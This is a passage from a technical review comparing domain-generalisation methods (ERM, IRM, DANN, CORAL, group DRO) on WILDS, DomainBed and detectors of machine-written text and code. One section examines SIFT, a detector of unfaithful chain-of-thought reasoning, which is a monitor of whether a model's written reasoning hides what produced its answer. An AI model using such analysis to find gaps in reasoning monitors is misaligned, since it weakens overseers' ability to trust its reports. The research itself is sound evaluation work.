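| All seven datasets, settings chosen on the test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.2% |
| Colored MNIST, settings chosen on training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 51.5% |
| Colored MNIST, settings chosen on the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 58.3% |

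No method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one percentage point under any model-selection rule. ERM also outperformed the best published results on four of the datasets, including PACS (85.7% against 84.5%). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, stronger image augmentation and careful tuning, and add that the other methods might improve with the same changes. Many earlier gains therefore came from comparisons with a weak baseline.

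On Colored MNIST, IRM beat ordinary training by almost 12 points, but only when settings were chosen using data from the test domain. Choosing them on held-out training data favours models that use colour.

### CivilComments, Amazon reviews and Py150

WILDS, the collection by Koh and colleagues, extended this kind of comparison to text. Its 2021 results cover ERM, IRM, group DRO and CORAL. CORAL has the same aim as DANN but needs no second classifier, because it directly penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of their features.

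Koh and colleagues chose settings using a validation set. For Amazon reviews and code, this set came from domains absent from both training and test. They tuned the learning rate for ERM and reused it for the other methods, tuning only the penalty weight for those (four values for IRM and three for CORAL). This gave ERM a slight advantage. They used three seeds for most datasets and five for CivilComments.

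CivilComments contains about 450,000 comments on online articles. At least ten crowdworkers rated each comment, and the majority decided whether it counts as toxic. The main score is worst-group accuracy over 16 groups, one for each combination of label and demographic identity. The groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities.

In the Amazon task, the classifier predicts a review's rating from one to five stars, and each reviewer is a domain. The training set has 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, and the test set has 75 reviews from each of 1,334 other reviewers. The main score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so a model scores well only if it is accurate for about 90% of reviewers.

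Py150 contains 150,000 Python files from 8,421 repositories, and each repository is a domain. The task is code completion, or predicting the next token from the preceding ones. The main score is accuracy on class and method names. Py150 does not test whether a classifier can label whole programs, for example as vulnerable or AI-written.

| Main score on the shifted test data | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
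|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, worst group | 56.0% | 65.6% | 66.3% | 70.0% |
| Amazon reviews, 10th-percentile reviewer | 53.8% | 52.9% | 52.4% | 53.3% |
| Py150, class and method names | 67.9% | 65.9% | 64.3% | 65.9% |

The differences on Amazon reviews are tiny. Each reviewer has 75 reviews, so a single review changes that reviewer's accuracy by 1.3 points, which is about the gap between ERM and IRM. Average accuracy over all 100,050 test reviews is a more precise measure, and ERM is also highest on it, at 71.9% against 71.1% for CORAL, 70.5% for IRM and 70.0% for group DRO.

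On Py150, IRM did worse than ERM both on repositories seen in training (67.3% against 75.4%) and on new ones (64.3% against 67.9%). Its gap between the two was smaller (3.0 points against 7.5) because it trailed ERM by more on the familiar repositories.

### Why CivilComments was the exception

IRM and CORAL each improved worst-group accuracy on CivilComments by about ten points over their ERM baseline. Koh and colleagues attribute these gains to how the training data was sampled. For this experiment they defined four domains, one for each combination of label and whether the comment mentions Black people. Their implementation of IRM and CORAL draws equally often from each domain, whereas the ERM baseline used the comments in their original proportions.

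They also trained a model with the same equal sampling and no penalty, to separate the effect of the sampling from that of the penalty. Its worst-group accuracy was 66.2%, compared with 66.3% for IRM and 65.6% for CORAL, so the penalties gave no measurable improvement. An even simpler method, sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally often without using identity labels, reached 69.2%. Group DRO reached 70.0%, a difference within the variation between seeds. Balancing the classes lowered average accuracy from 92.2% to 89.8%.

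Balancing helps because toxic comments are a minority. A model trained with ERM labels too few comments as toxic, so it does worst on groups of toxic comments. Its accuracy was 57.4% on toxic comments that mention religions other than Christianity and Islam. Much of the low worst-group score therefore came from errors on the rarer class, which can occur without a shortcut based on identity.

Differences between identities remained after the researchers corrected for class frequency. A version of group DRO that balanced the losses of the two classes wrongly flagged 7.4% of the non-toxic comments that mention Christians and 27.8% of those that mention Black people. The gap may reflect a shortcut, but some groups may also have noisier labels or comments that are harder to judge.

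The four domains were also a poor choice for testing IRM or CORAL, because each contains only one class. CORAL's penalty pushes the features of toxic and non-toxic comments towards the same mean, which works against the classification loss. For IRM, the best classifier labels everything toxic in a domain of toxic comments and everything non-toxic in a domain of non-toxic comments. A single classifier can be optimal in all four domains only if the representation separates the classes perfectly. This may be why tuning selected the lowest penalty weight for IRM. The experiment therefore shows where the gain came from but does not test IRM on domains that each contain both classes.

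### Adding unlabelled data from the target

The original WILDS comparison did not include DANN. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues added unlabelled data to eight of the ten datasets and then tested DANN in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021). For Amazon reviews, they added 268,761 unlabelled reviews that were written by the test reviewers but were not in the test set. They tuned each method by random search and again chose settings using the validation domains.

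| Main score | Amazon reviews | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, labelled data only | 54.2% | 66.6% |
| DANN | 53.3% | not tested |
| CORAL | 53.3% | not tested |
| Training on the model's own guessed labels | 52.3% | 66.9% |
| Further pretraining on the unlabelled text | 53.9% | 65.7% |
| ERM with true labels for the added data | 56.4% | 69.4% |

DANN scored 0.9 points below ERM on Amazon reviews, again a difference of less than one review in 75. A faulty implementation probably didn't cause this, because DANN beat ERM with the same code when Sagawa and colleagues trained on photographs and tested on sketches. They did not run DANN on CivilComments, probably because its training and test comments mention the same identities, so there is no separate target domain to match.

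In the last row, the score rose by only 2.2 points even with true labels for more than a quarter of a million reviews by the test reviewers themselves, so there was little to gain. Most of the gap between the average reviewer and the 10th-percentile reviewer must therefore come from something other than unfamiliar reviewers. Some people's ratings are hard to infer from what they write. For example, one five-star review complains that the colour of a pair of shoes fades very quickly.

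ERM scores 66.6% on CivilComments in Sagawa and colleagues' comparison, up from 56.0% in the original, because they balanced the classes for ERM too. That change alone brought ERM level with the earlier result for IRM.

Further pretraining did not help on either dataset, although it raised accuracy in experiments by Karouzos and colleagues and by Uppaal and colleagues. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that BERT's original training text already resembled online comments and product reviews. They also note that the WILDS scores measure performance on small subpopulations, whereas earlier work adapted models to new kinds of text.

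### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on CivilComments has raised worst-group accuracy further, mostly by changing how much each group counts in training. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) keeps the text features fixed and compares training objectives for the classifier on top. Its own objective extends group DRO by giving a weight of 1 − ε to the least favourable mixture of groups and ε to the single worst data point. Compared with ERM, this raised worst-group accuracy by 49.4 points and lowered average accuracy by 6.3 points. It outperformed ordinary group DRO on both measures. Because the features were fixed, the entire gain came from fitting the classifier to a different balance of examples.

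*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) acts on the representation instead, which makes it more similar to the invariance methods. Its worst-group accuracy was 74.0% on CivilComments and 76.8% on MNLI, compared with 63.7% and 66.8% for ERM. However, some of the CivilComments figures for competing methods come from other publications, so the methods did not all have the same tuning budget.

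The size of such gains depends heavily on the baseline. ERM's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments is 56.0% in the original WILDS results, 58.6% in the Correct-N-Contrast experiments and 63.7% here, and balancing the classes raised it to between 66.6% and 69.2%. A new method therefore needs to be compared with class-balanced ERM on the same encoder before any gain can be credited to its regulariser.

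*Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) compares IRM with other ways of weighting the models in an ensemble. On HuffPost, a set of news headlines grouped by year, IRM was 78.4% accurate overall and 77.0% in the worst year. The paper's own method was 0.4 and 0.2 points more accurate, respectively. On CivilComments, IRM was 69.8% accurate overall and 56.5% on the worst group. Because the experiment uses IRM to combine models, it provides little evidence about whether the penalty improves an encoder.

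### Explanations for the null results

The domains in a natural benchmark may not differ in the way the method needs. IRM, for example, assumes that the genuine features keep the same link to the label in every domain, which is doubtful when the domains are Amazon reviewers. If one reviewer gives shoes they call "decent" five stars and another gives them three, the relationship between text and rating varies across domains, and a penalty that removes unstable features may remove the sentiment too.

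There may also be too few training domains. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that the theory behind these methods assumes many, very diverse training domains. In one version, the training data must include every combination of genuine and irrelevant features. With only a few domains, nobody can check whether a representation that seems invariant will stay invariant in other domains.

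Vuong and colleagues add that a classifier can generalise only if the representation it is built on keeps all the information about the stable features. A penalty that makes the training domains look alike can remove some of this information. In the two-domain example, DANN favours discarding the genuine cue. Vuong and colleagues recommend combining several models or averaging a model's weights over the course of training, which they argue helps to preserve the information. One weight-averaging method, SWAD, has clearly outperformed ERM on image benchmarks.

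A shortage of training domains could explain the results on DomainBed, but it explains those on WILDS less well, because Amazon reviews has 1,252 training domains and Py150 has 5,477. Nguyen and colleagues also found in their image experiments that accuracy eventually fell as they added domains.

For Amazon reviews, small batches may have been a bigger problem. Koh and colleagues trained with eight reviews per batch, so they estimated each penalty from at most eight reviews. From so few examples, CORAL compared covariances among hundreds of features, and IRM estimated how well calibrated the model was for each reviewer. Such noisy penalties could lower accuracy even if the intended invariance would be useful.

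Pretraining may already provide much of the robustness that these methods are meant to add. In a separate experiment, Koh and colleagues trained BERT on Amazon reviews from four product categories and tested it on others. For each new category, they also trained a comparison model on reviews from that category to measure the accuracy lost to the shift. The loss was 7.8 points for clothing and 2.0 for pet supplies, but small or absent for most categories. Some of the comparison models had much less training data, which may hide part of the loss. They left this shift out of the main benchmark because it caused so little consistent loss of accuracy.

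Pretraining also complicates the idea of an unseen domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises DomainBed for defining the task without addressing pretrained weights, which may already contain information about the test domain. An ERM baseline built on such weights is partly a test of the pretraining data. But even with pretraining, DistilBERT trained by ordinary ERM on CivilComments did 36 points worse on its worst group than on average.

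### Do the benchmarks match the methods' assumptions?

Defenders of invariance methods reply that a benchmark can show these methods' advantage only if a shortcut fails in the test domain and the training data do not already expose that failure. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) tests this with variants of Colored MNIST. The baseline methods' worst-domain accuracy was far below their median when colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in the added domain, but much closer to it when they agreed 20% of the time.

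The difference comes from how often each feature matches the label in the pooled training data. A digit's shape matches its label 75% of the time. If colour matches the label 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in three equally large training domains, its pooled rate is 80%. ERM therefore relies on colour and is 10% accurate in the test domain, where colour is usually misleading. If the rates are 90%, 80% and 20%, the pooled rate falls to 63%, so ERM relies on shape and is 75% accurate in every domain. One training domain where the shortcut fails is enough to make ERM robust here, so an invariance penalty adds little.

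Natural benchmarks may often resemble the second case, because a large and varied training set is likely to include domains in which a given shortcut fails. They may also contain no test domain that reverses the shortcut, in which case ERM scores higher by using it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in all their datasets except Colored MNIST, the domain changes how the images look but probably not how they relate to labels. They also question whether sketches and cartoons are realistic targets, since anyone who needed to classify cartoons could label a few.

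This reply accounts for many of the null results, but it also narrows the case for using the methods. A developer would have to know that the shortcut varies across the training domains, but not enough to stop ERM from relying on it, and that it will fail after deployment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe such assumptions as untestable in advance. Choosing settings remains a problem even when the assumptions hold. Colored MNIST satisfies IRM's assumptions by design, yet in DomainBed IRM beat ERM on it only when the researchers tuned IRM on labelled data from the test domain or on training domains held out in turn. The second method gave a much smaller lead, of two points.

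## Detectors of machine-written text and of unfaithful reasoning

A detector of machine-written text classifies a text as written by a person or by a language model. Its data is certain to shift after training, because new language models keep appearing and people use them for topics and in languages that the detector's training data did not cover. In early 2025 the Hugging Face Hub, a website for sharing models, hosted more than 170,000 open models that generate text. Detectors of unfaithful reasoning judge whether the reasoning a model writes before its answer actually produced that answer. They have a similar problem, because the signs of unfaithfulness can differ between models, tasks and languages.

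Unlike researchers who collect product reviews, developers of text detectors can generate the machine-written examples themselves. They can therefore make both classes equally common in every training domain, so unequal class rates no longer limit DANN.

### TASTE: hiding the language

Li, Zhou and Xie (2026), in *Learning from Dictionary*, use adversarial training to make a detector work in languages absent from its training data. Their system, TASTE, trains an attacker and a detector together. The attacker replaces words in the text with translations from dictionaries, so that one passage mixes several languages, and the detector learns to classify these mixed texts. An additional adversarial loss encourages features that are the same in every language, which is DANN's aim when the domains are languages.

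In tests on nine languages and eight types of attack, TASTE outperformed eight existing detectors, raising average F1 by 0.064 and lowering the average success rate of attacks by 3.8%. The gain in F1 is large compared with what DANN achieved in most of the sentiment experiments, but it is the combined effect of the whole system. Training on the mixed texts, which contain foreign words but keep their original labels, could improve transfer even without the adversarial loss. The detector could also still do badly in an individual language despite a good average.

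### DeTeCtive: learning the generators' styles

DeTeCtive, a detector from 2024, uses a multi-level contrastive loss to learn fine differences in writing style that separate one generator from another. A cross-group loss would instead pull together machine-written texts from different generators. Separating generators is necessary to identify which model wrote a text. If the detector only has to distinguish machine-written text from human writing, the approach relies on a new generator's style being closer to that of known generators than to human writing.

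In *OpenTuringBench*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) compared DeTeCtive with other detectors. They took 41,426 news articles written by people and had seven open language models write articles for the same headlines. They trained every detector only on this news data, then tested it on essays by the same seven models, and on texts by people and by an eighth model, Yi-1.5.

| F1 | Naming the author, news | Naming the author, essays | Human or machine, essays | Human or machine, new generator |
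|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTBDetector | 0.997 | 0.510 | 0.981 | 0.999 |
| DeTeCtive | 0.997 | 0.456 | 0.946 | 0.998 |
| OpenAI Detector | 0.990 | 0.429 | 0.724 | 0.887 |
| ChatGPT Detector | 0.986 | 0.392 | 0.731 | 0.705 |
| LM Detector | 0.990 | 0.298 | 0.988 | 0.999 |
| Log-Rank | 0.320 | 0.280 | 0.993 | 0.919 |
| Entropy | 0.141 | 0.113 | 0.999 | 0.680 |

OTBDetector, La Cava and Tagarelli's own method, uses a triplet loss and assigns each text to the author whose average representation is nearest. The next four detectors are fine-tuned language encoders. Log-Rank and Entropy measure how predictable each word is to a small language model.

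DeTeCtive scored 0.456 at identifying which model wrote an essay. That is less than half its score on news, but only OTBDetector did better on essays. OTBDetector also has an encoder that can process longer texts, so its lead may not come from its loss function.

The essay test is much less informative about how well a detector distinguishes people from machines, because it contains only machine-written essays. A detector that always answered "machine" would get a perfect score, and the Entropy detector nearly always gives that answer. In the test with the new generator, where about half of the texts were human-written, only 51.6% of the texts it labelled "machine" were machine-written. DeTeCtive's score of 0.946 on the essay test means that it missed about 10% of the essays, but the test cannot measure how often it would label a human-written essay as machine-written.

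The LM Detector, a version of DistilBERT fine-tuned to recognise machine-written text, missed fewer essays than DeTeCtive and did equally well on the new generator, but was much worse at identifying the author. In this benchmark, the contrastive methods therefore helped to tell generators apart, but not to distinguish machine-written from human text in a new kind of writing. The training data contained seven generators but only one kind of writing, so no method could learn which features of a generator's style carry over from news to essays. The near-perfect scores on the new generator are also weak evidence, because that generator is a single model that shares its architecture with one of the seven in the training data.

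### DoGEN and DEER: keeping domain-specific experts

An alternative design keeps the features specific to each domain and learns when to use them. Tripathi, Dugan and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Gating Ensemble Networks for AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained ten detectors, or "experts", on ten kinds of text from the MAGE benchmark, including news, restaurant reviews and Reddit posts. Their system, DoGEN, uses another model to estimate which of the ten domains a new text most resembles, then averages the scores of the two most relevant experts, weighted by that estimate.

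They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine-written text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Random scores would give 50%. The table shows results on RAID, a separate benchmark, and averages over the four kinds of MAGE text absent from training.

| AUROC | RAID | Four unseen MAGE domains |
|---|---|---|
| One detector with 1.8 billion parameters | 93.3% | 71.0% |
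| One detector with 32 billion parameters | 94.7% | 92.2% |
| Ten 1.8-billion experts with equal votes | 92.7% | 65.5% |
| DoGEN | 95.8% | 72.2% |

Tripathi and colleagues emphasise that DoGEN beat the 32-billion-parameter detector by 1.1 points on RAID. But it trailed the larger detector by 20 points on the unseen MAGE domains. On summaries of dialogues it scored 45.6%, worse than random, while the larger detector scored 90.5%. Similarity to the training domains does not explain the difference between the benchmarks, because the unseen MAGE domains include news articles and film reviews, which both have close counterparts in the training data.

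*DEER* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines domain-specific and shared knowledge in one network. A RoBERTa encoder feeds several small expert networks, some trained on a single domain and others on all domains. A router then learns by reinforcement learning which domain's experts to use for each text. Its reward is the probability the chosen experts give the correct label minus the probability they give the wrong one, relative to the average of this difference over all choices. Ma and colleagues preferred a learned router to choosing the most similar domain because, in a preliminary experiment, that domain's detector was often wrong on texts that another domain's detector classified correctly.

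They trained on five MAGE domains and tested on five others. DEER's average F1 on the unseen domains was 2.92 points higher than that of the best rival, MGT-Prism, which looks for domain-invariant features. The rivals also included EAGLE, a detector with a gradient reversal layer, and the memory-based contrastive method of Tan, He and colleagues. Keeping domain-specific features therefore worked better here than three methods designed to find shared ones. The averages for the different versions of DEER suggest why:

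| Version | Mean F1 on unseen domains |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa without experts | 79.9% |
| Shared experts only | 83.5% |
| Domain-specific experts only | 83.8% |
| Both, with a randomly chosen domain | 84.2% |
| Both, but only the shared experts used on unseen domains | 85.1% |
| Both, with learned routing (DEER) | 85.7% |

DEER kept 4.3 of its 5.8-point gain over plain RoBERTa when the domain was chosen at random, so most of the benefit did not depend on finding the right expert. Using only the shared experts at test time reduced the gain by only 0.6 points, provided that the domain-specific experts had been present in training. The domain-specific experts may learn patterns specific to their domains and leave the shared experts with features that transfer better, which would make the design more like the invariance methods than it first appears. The extra networks may also help by adding capacity.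 The fairest baseline would be a version of RoBERTa with equally many experts but no domain labels. The closest to this is the version with only shared experts, which gained 3.6 points.

### SIFT: IRM and DANN for judging reasoning

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. It is unfaithful if it omits something that produced the answer, such as a hint in the question. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) studies whether detectors of unfaithful reasoning give consistent verdicts. It used 750 questions, each in ten conditions with two models, and 14,996 of the resulting chains of thought passed checks. Some conditions, such as paraphrasing or translating the text, should leave its faithfulness unchanged, so if the verdict changes, the detector is wrong about one of the two versions.

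The paper's detector, also called SIFT, uses the model's internal activations. It measures how these change between layers and between reasoning steps, how early the final answer can be predicted from them, and how stable the model's attention is. A small network classifies each chain from these features. Training treats each type of harmless change as a domain and adds an IRM penalty and a DANN loss. SIFT can also abstain, and does so on 51% of the chains.

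Mohammad and colleagues trained copies of each detector with different random seeds, which determine the initial weights and the order of the data. They used disagreements between the copies to estimate how many inconsistent classifications were due to the seed rather than to the change in the text.

| Detector | Inconsistent verdicts | From the seed | From the shift | Share from the seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
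| Biasing features | 31.0% | 9.3% | 21.7% | 30% |
| Counterfactual | 28.0% | 8.4% | 19.6% | 30% |
| Hidden-state probe | 25.0% | 7.5% | 17.5% | 30% |
| Instance-level | 27.0% | 8.1% | 18.9% | 30% |
| Attribution-consistency | 28.2% | 23.2% | 5.0% | 82% |
| SIFT | 10.2% | 2.8% | 7.4% | 27% |

The paper's headline result is that SIFT reduced inconsistent verdicts by 64% compared with the best baseline. That figure compares SIFT's rate of 10.2% with attribution-consistency's 28.2%, but the hidden-state probe was a more consistent baseline, and the reduction compared with it is 59%. The baselines also judged every chain, while SIFT skipped the half it was least sure about, which included most of the hard cases. When all the detectors judged 70% of the chains, SIFT's rate was 9% and the best baselines' was 17%, a reduction of a little under half.

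SIFT's advantage was smaller in a direct test of transfer. Its AUROC was 0.71 on new subject areas and 0.65 in a new language, compared with 0.70 and 0.62 for the hidden-state probe, a simple linear classifier. Both had an AUROC of 0.68 on new models.

### How much of the instability comes from random seeds?

Mohammad and colleagues conclude that over 80% of the instability comes from random seeds rather than distribution shift. Their data support this for only one of the six detectors, attribution-consistency. For the other five, the shift accounts for at least 70%.

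Their experiment with ensembles provides a further check. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained copies of a model, which reduces the noise from any one seed. Suppose a detector's scores for some text are normally distributed across seeds, with a mean one standard deviation above the threshold. One copy's score falls below the threshold 16% of the time, so two copies disagree 27% of the time. The average of four independent copies has half the standard deviation, so it falls below the threshold only 2.3% of the time, and two such ensembles disagree 4.4% of the time.

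The improvement is smaller for texts closer to the threshold. If scores are spread evenly around it, halving the noise halves the number of disagreements caused by seeds. Three of the baselines closely match this. With four copies, the instance-level detector's inconsistent verdicts fell from 27.0% to 22.9%, a drop of about half the 8.1 points attributed to seeds. The hidden-state probe and the counterfactual detector also lost about half of the instability attributed to seeds. But the attribution-consistency detector's rate fell only from 28.2% to 24.1%. If seeds caused 23.2 points of its instability, averaging should have removed nearly 12 points instead of about four. The estimate of 82% is therefore doubtful even for the one detector whose results seem to support the paper's conclusion.

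### Ensembles as a baseline for invariance training

Ensembling can reduce seed noise without domain labels or an invariance penalty, so researchers need to compare any gain from IRM or DANN with the gain from an ensemble. Mohammad and colleagues made this kind of comparison for SIFT, using a score that combines consistency under harmless changes with sensitivity to changes that affect faithfulness. A single SIFT detector scored 0.72, the best single baseline 0.67, and an ensemble of four instance-level detectors 0.71. An ensemble of four SIFT detectors scored 0.76, so SIFT led by 0.05 both between single detectors and between ensembles. When both methods judged 70% of the chains, SIFT scored 0.64 and the comparison method 0.62, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.21). Mohammad and colleagues describe this comparison method as an ensemble in one place and as a single detector in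 another.

The near tie applies only to the combined score. The instance-level ensemble still gave inconsistent verdicts 22.9% of the time, more than twice SIFT's rate.

A more serious problem is that SIFT's reported combined score contradicts the paper's definition. The paper defines the score as the harmonic mean of consistency and sensitivity, multiplied by the share of chains that the detector judges. SIFT judges 49% of chains, so its score cannot exceed 0.49, yet the paper reports 0.72. SIFT's reported consistency (90%) and sensitivity (76%) give a score of about 0.40. The instance-level detector judges every chain and scores about 0.74 by the same formula, so applying the definition would reverse the ranking.

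The share of chains judged also makes the ablation harder to interpret. Mohammad and colleagues removed one component at a time. Without the IRM penalty, inconsistent verdicts rose from 10% to 21% and the combined score fell from 0.72 to 0.52. Without the DANN loss, inconsistent verdicts rose to 18% and the score fell to 0.56. But SIFT also judged a smaller share of chains in these versions, 35% without the IRM penalty and 38% without the DANN loss. The score fell by almost exactly the same proportion as the share judged, so the drop may mostly be due to SIFT judging fewer chains.

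Another experiment fixed that share at 70% and varied the network, the training method and the number of copies separately:

| Combined score at 70% coverage | One copy | Four copies averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Instance-level network, ordinary training | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Instance-level network, IRM and DANN | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| SIFT network, ordinary training | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| SIFT network, IRM and DANN | 0.66 | 0.70 |

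Averaging four copies added 0.04 in every row, while IRM and DANN together added 0.02 or 0.03. An ensemble of ordinary instance-level detectors scored 0.66, the same as a single copy of the full SIFT system. These scores have the same problem as before, since a score of 0.70 at 70% coverage would require a perfect detector. The 95% confidence intervals are ±0.02, so the gain from invariance training is also uncertain.

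This experiment's design is still a good model for testing invariance methods, because it shows whether a penalty helps once seed noise has been reduced. In the table, the IRM and DANN penalties help an ensemble as much as a single copy. This suggests that they do more than make the representation more similar between seeds, which Mohammad and colleagues propose as the main way they work. If that were their only effect, they should help the ensemble less, because averaging has already removed some of the noise.

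An ensemble is easier to build than SIFT but not necessarily faster to run. The instance-level detector takes 67 milliseconds per chain, so four copies would take 268 milliseconds unless they shared some of the computation, compared with 156 milliseconds for one copy of SIFT.

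## Detecting AI-written code in unseen languages and settings

A detector of AI-written code judges whether a person or a language model wrote a program. Universities want them to check assignments, and employers want them to check coding tests. The programs being checked may come from a programming language or setting that the training data did not include. The setting is the purpose of the code, such as solving an algorithm puzzle, supporting a research paper or running in production.

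Direct evidence on DANN, IRM and cross-group contrastive losses is scarce for this task. Khamitov's (2026) master's thesis, *Detecting Machine-Generated Code in Multiple Programming Languages and Domains*, compares about ten detection methods but proposes these three only as future work. The closest evidence comes from contrastive losses that pair programs by class, and from competition entries that tried to improve robustness with other methods.

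### SemEval-2026 Task 13

SemEval is an annual series of competitions in language processing. In Subtask A of its Task 13 for 2026, entrants had to distinguish human-written from machine-written programs. For training, they received 500,000 labelled solutions to algorithm problems, with 91.5% in Python, 4.7% in C++ and 3.9% in Java. The 500,000 test programs also cover Go, PHP, C#, C and JavaScript, and they include research and production code. The organisers ranked entries by macro-F1 and hid the test labels, but released a sample of 1,000 labelled test programs. They did not allow extra training data or models already fine-tuned to detect AI-written code.

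Class frequencies also shift, with machine-written programs making up 52.3% of the training data but only 22.3% of the labelled sample. If the representations of the two datasets were exactly aligned, a classifier's error rates on them would sum to at least 0.30, by the limit for unequal class rates.

This mix also determines the macro-F1 of a detector that ignores the code. On the sample, always answering "human" scores 0.437, always answering "machine" scores 0.182, and tossing a coin scores about 0.458.

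### Near-perfect validation scores, then worse than guessing

Khamitov fine-tuned CodeBERT, an encoder pretrained on code, with ordinary cross-entropy. It scored 0.988 on validation programs in the three training languages and 0.403 on the labelled test sample. ModernBERT, a newer encoder that accepts much longer inputs, also scored 0.988 in validation but 0.243 on the sample. In *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the features of three pretrained code encoders. These classifiers scored 0.95 to 0.98 in validation and 0.25 to 0.49 on the same sample.

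The change in class frequencies cannot explain this collapse by itself. A detector that recognised 99% of each class would still score about 0.986 on the sample. The fine-tuned detectors fail because they label far too much human-written code as machine-written. CodeBERT's accuracy on the sample was 41.2%, so it misclassified 58.8% of the programs. At most 22.3 points of that can be missed machine-written programs. So at least 36.5 points must be false alarms, meaning CodeBERT flagged at least 47% of the human-written programs.

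Subhiksha, Sanjai and colleagues (2026), in *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, saw the same pattern with CodeBERT. On unseen languages and settings, its recall for machine-written code was 87.9% and its precision was 22.1%. If their test data had the same mix of human- and machine-written code as the labelled sample, a flagged program was no more likely to be machine-written than one chosen at random.

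Yotkova and colleagues suspect that the encoders learn cues specific to Python, such as indentation, which is part of Python's syntax but mostly optional in C# or JavaScript. Detectors may also learn shortcuts from the setting. Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) examined which tokens most influenced their detectors in *AICD Bench*, a benchmark with a similar task, and found that the detectors relied too heavily on competitive-programming templates, such as "#include" lines and a class named "Solution".

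### Triplet loss and the decision threshold

Khamitov next trained ModernBERT with a triplet loss. Each batch contained eight programs from each class. For each program in turn, the loss was

max(0, 0.3 + d_same − d_other),

where d_same is the distance to the farthest program of the same class in the batch and d_other is the distance to the nearest program of the other class. If these distances are 1.1 and 0.9, the loss is 0.5. A support vector machine (SVM) then classified the resulting representations.

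| Khamitov's detectors (macro-F1) | Validation | Labelled test sample | Official test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, cross-entropy | 0.988 | 0.243 | not submitted |
| CodeBERT, cross-entropy | 0.988 | 0.403 | not submitted |
| ModernBERT, triplet loss | not reported | 0.486 | not submitted |
| SVM on syntax-tree features | 0.963 | 0.549 | 0.467 |
| SVM on 23 style features | not reported | 0.580 | not submitted |
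| SVM on comment embeddings | not reported | 0.671 | 0.638 |

ModernBERT scored 0.243 with cross-entropy loss and 0.486 with triplet loss, but nearly all of the improvement could come from the decision threshold, the score above which a detector labels code as machine-written. Khamitov tuned the threshold for the triplet model and used the default for the cross-entropy model. Raising the threshold alone lifted the syntax-tree detector from 0.314 to 0.549, and Khamitov reports gains of 0.15 to 0.23 wherever he tuned it. A gain of 0.23 would raise the cross-entropy model's score from 0.243 to 0.473.

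Tuning the threshold can raise the score even if the representation contains no useful information. If no program exceeds the threshold, the detector labels every program as human-written and scores 0.437 on the sample. The triplet model scores only 0.049 above that and 0.028 above a coin toss. To isolate the effect of the loss, Khamitov would have had to tune the cross-entropy model's threshold in the same way.

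Khamitov probably chose the thresholds using the labelled test sample. He does not specify the data, but a detector that scores 0.963 in validation would gain little from a large change of threshold on the validation data. Every method he submitted also scored lower on the official test than on the sample, and the syntax-tree detector fell the most, by 0.082.

Thenmozhi, Adithya and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Bitzkrieg at SemEval-2026 Task 13*. They combined two fine-tuned CodeBERT models and then recalibrated the outputs by percentile. This raised macro-F1 from 0.47 to 0.56 without further training.

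Khamitov's experiment also doesn't test cross-group pairing. He balanced the training data by class and language, with 10,000 programs for each of the six combinations, but he balanced each batch only by class. The loss could still have favoured useful pairs, because if the encoder groups programs by language, the farthest program of the same class will often be in a different language, and the nearest program of the other class will often be in the same language. But every training program solves an algorithm problem, so no pair could contain programs from two settings.

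Balancing the languages was not enough by itself, because the cross-entropy model that scored 0.243 was trained on the same balanced subset of 60,000 programs. Khamitov still concludes that models consistently transfer better when trained on this subset than on the full, mostly Python training set.

### Comments as a hand-picked signal

Khamitov's best detector classifies programs using only their comments. It joins all the comments in a program into one text, encodes it with a general-purpose sentence encoder, and classifies the result with an SVM. Khamitov chose comments because language models tend to write long, instructive ones in any programming language, with phrases such as "This function computes". The detector scored 0.671 on the labelled sample and 0.638 on the official test. Its threshold was tuned too, but its score is far above what threshold tuning alone can achieve.

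Yotkova and colleagues found the same signal with much simpler features. They kept two of about 30 candidates, the share of lines that are comments and the share of words in the comments that are verbs. Combined with a measure of syntax errors near the end of the program, these features gave a macro-F1 of 0.648 in validation and 0.639 on the labelled sample. This detector scores much lower than CodeBERT in validation, but its score barely drops on new languages and settings.

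In both cases, people used their knowledge of the task to choose features that should carry over, and they needed no invariance penalty. But Khamitov's detector gives the same result for every program without comments, and anyone can evade it by deleting them.

A feature can also predict the label in the test data without being a reliable sign of AI authorship. Yotkova and colleagues noticed that about 5,000 of the training programs start with a line containing only the name of the language, such as "python". Language models often write this tag when they format code for display, and it apparently stayed in the data when the code was extracted. Labelling programs with the tag as machine-written and all others as human-written scored 0.05 higher than labelling every program as human-written. Because the tag predicts the label in both the training and test data, methods that keep stable features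 would not remove it, even though the signal would disappear if a student copied the code without the tag.

### Other routes to robustness

None of the eight teams discussed in this section lists DANN, IRM or contrastive pairs across languages among its main methods, although others among the 81 entrants may have tried them. The eight teams' results are therefore a baseline for invariance methods to beat.

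Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, came closest to the idea of invariance. They cite the DANN and IRM literature as motivation but use a consistency loss instead. For each training program, they make a second version in which generic tokens replace all names, strings and numbers, and a third with fragments of ordinary text inserted. The loss is

cross-entropy + λ·D(original, generic) + (λ/2)·D(original, mixed),

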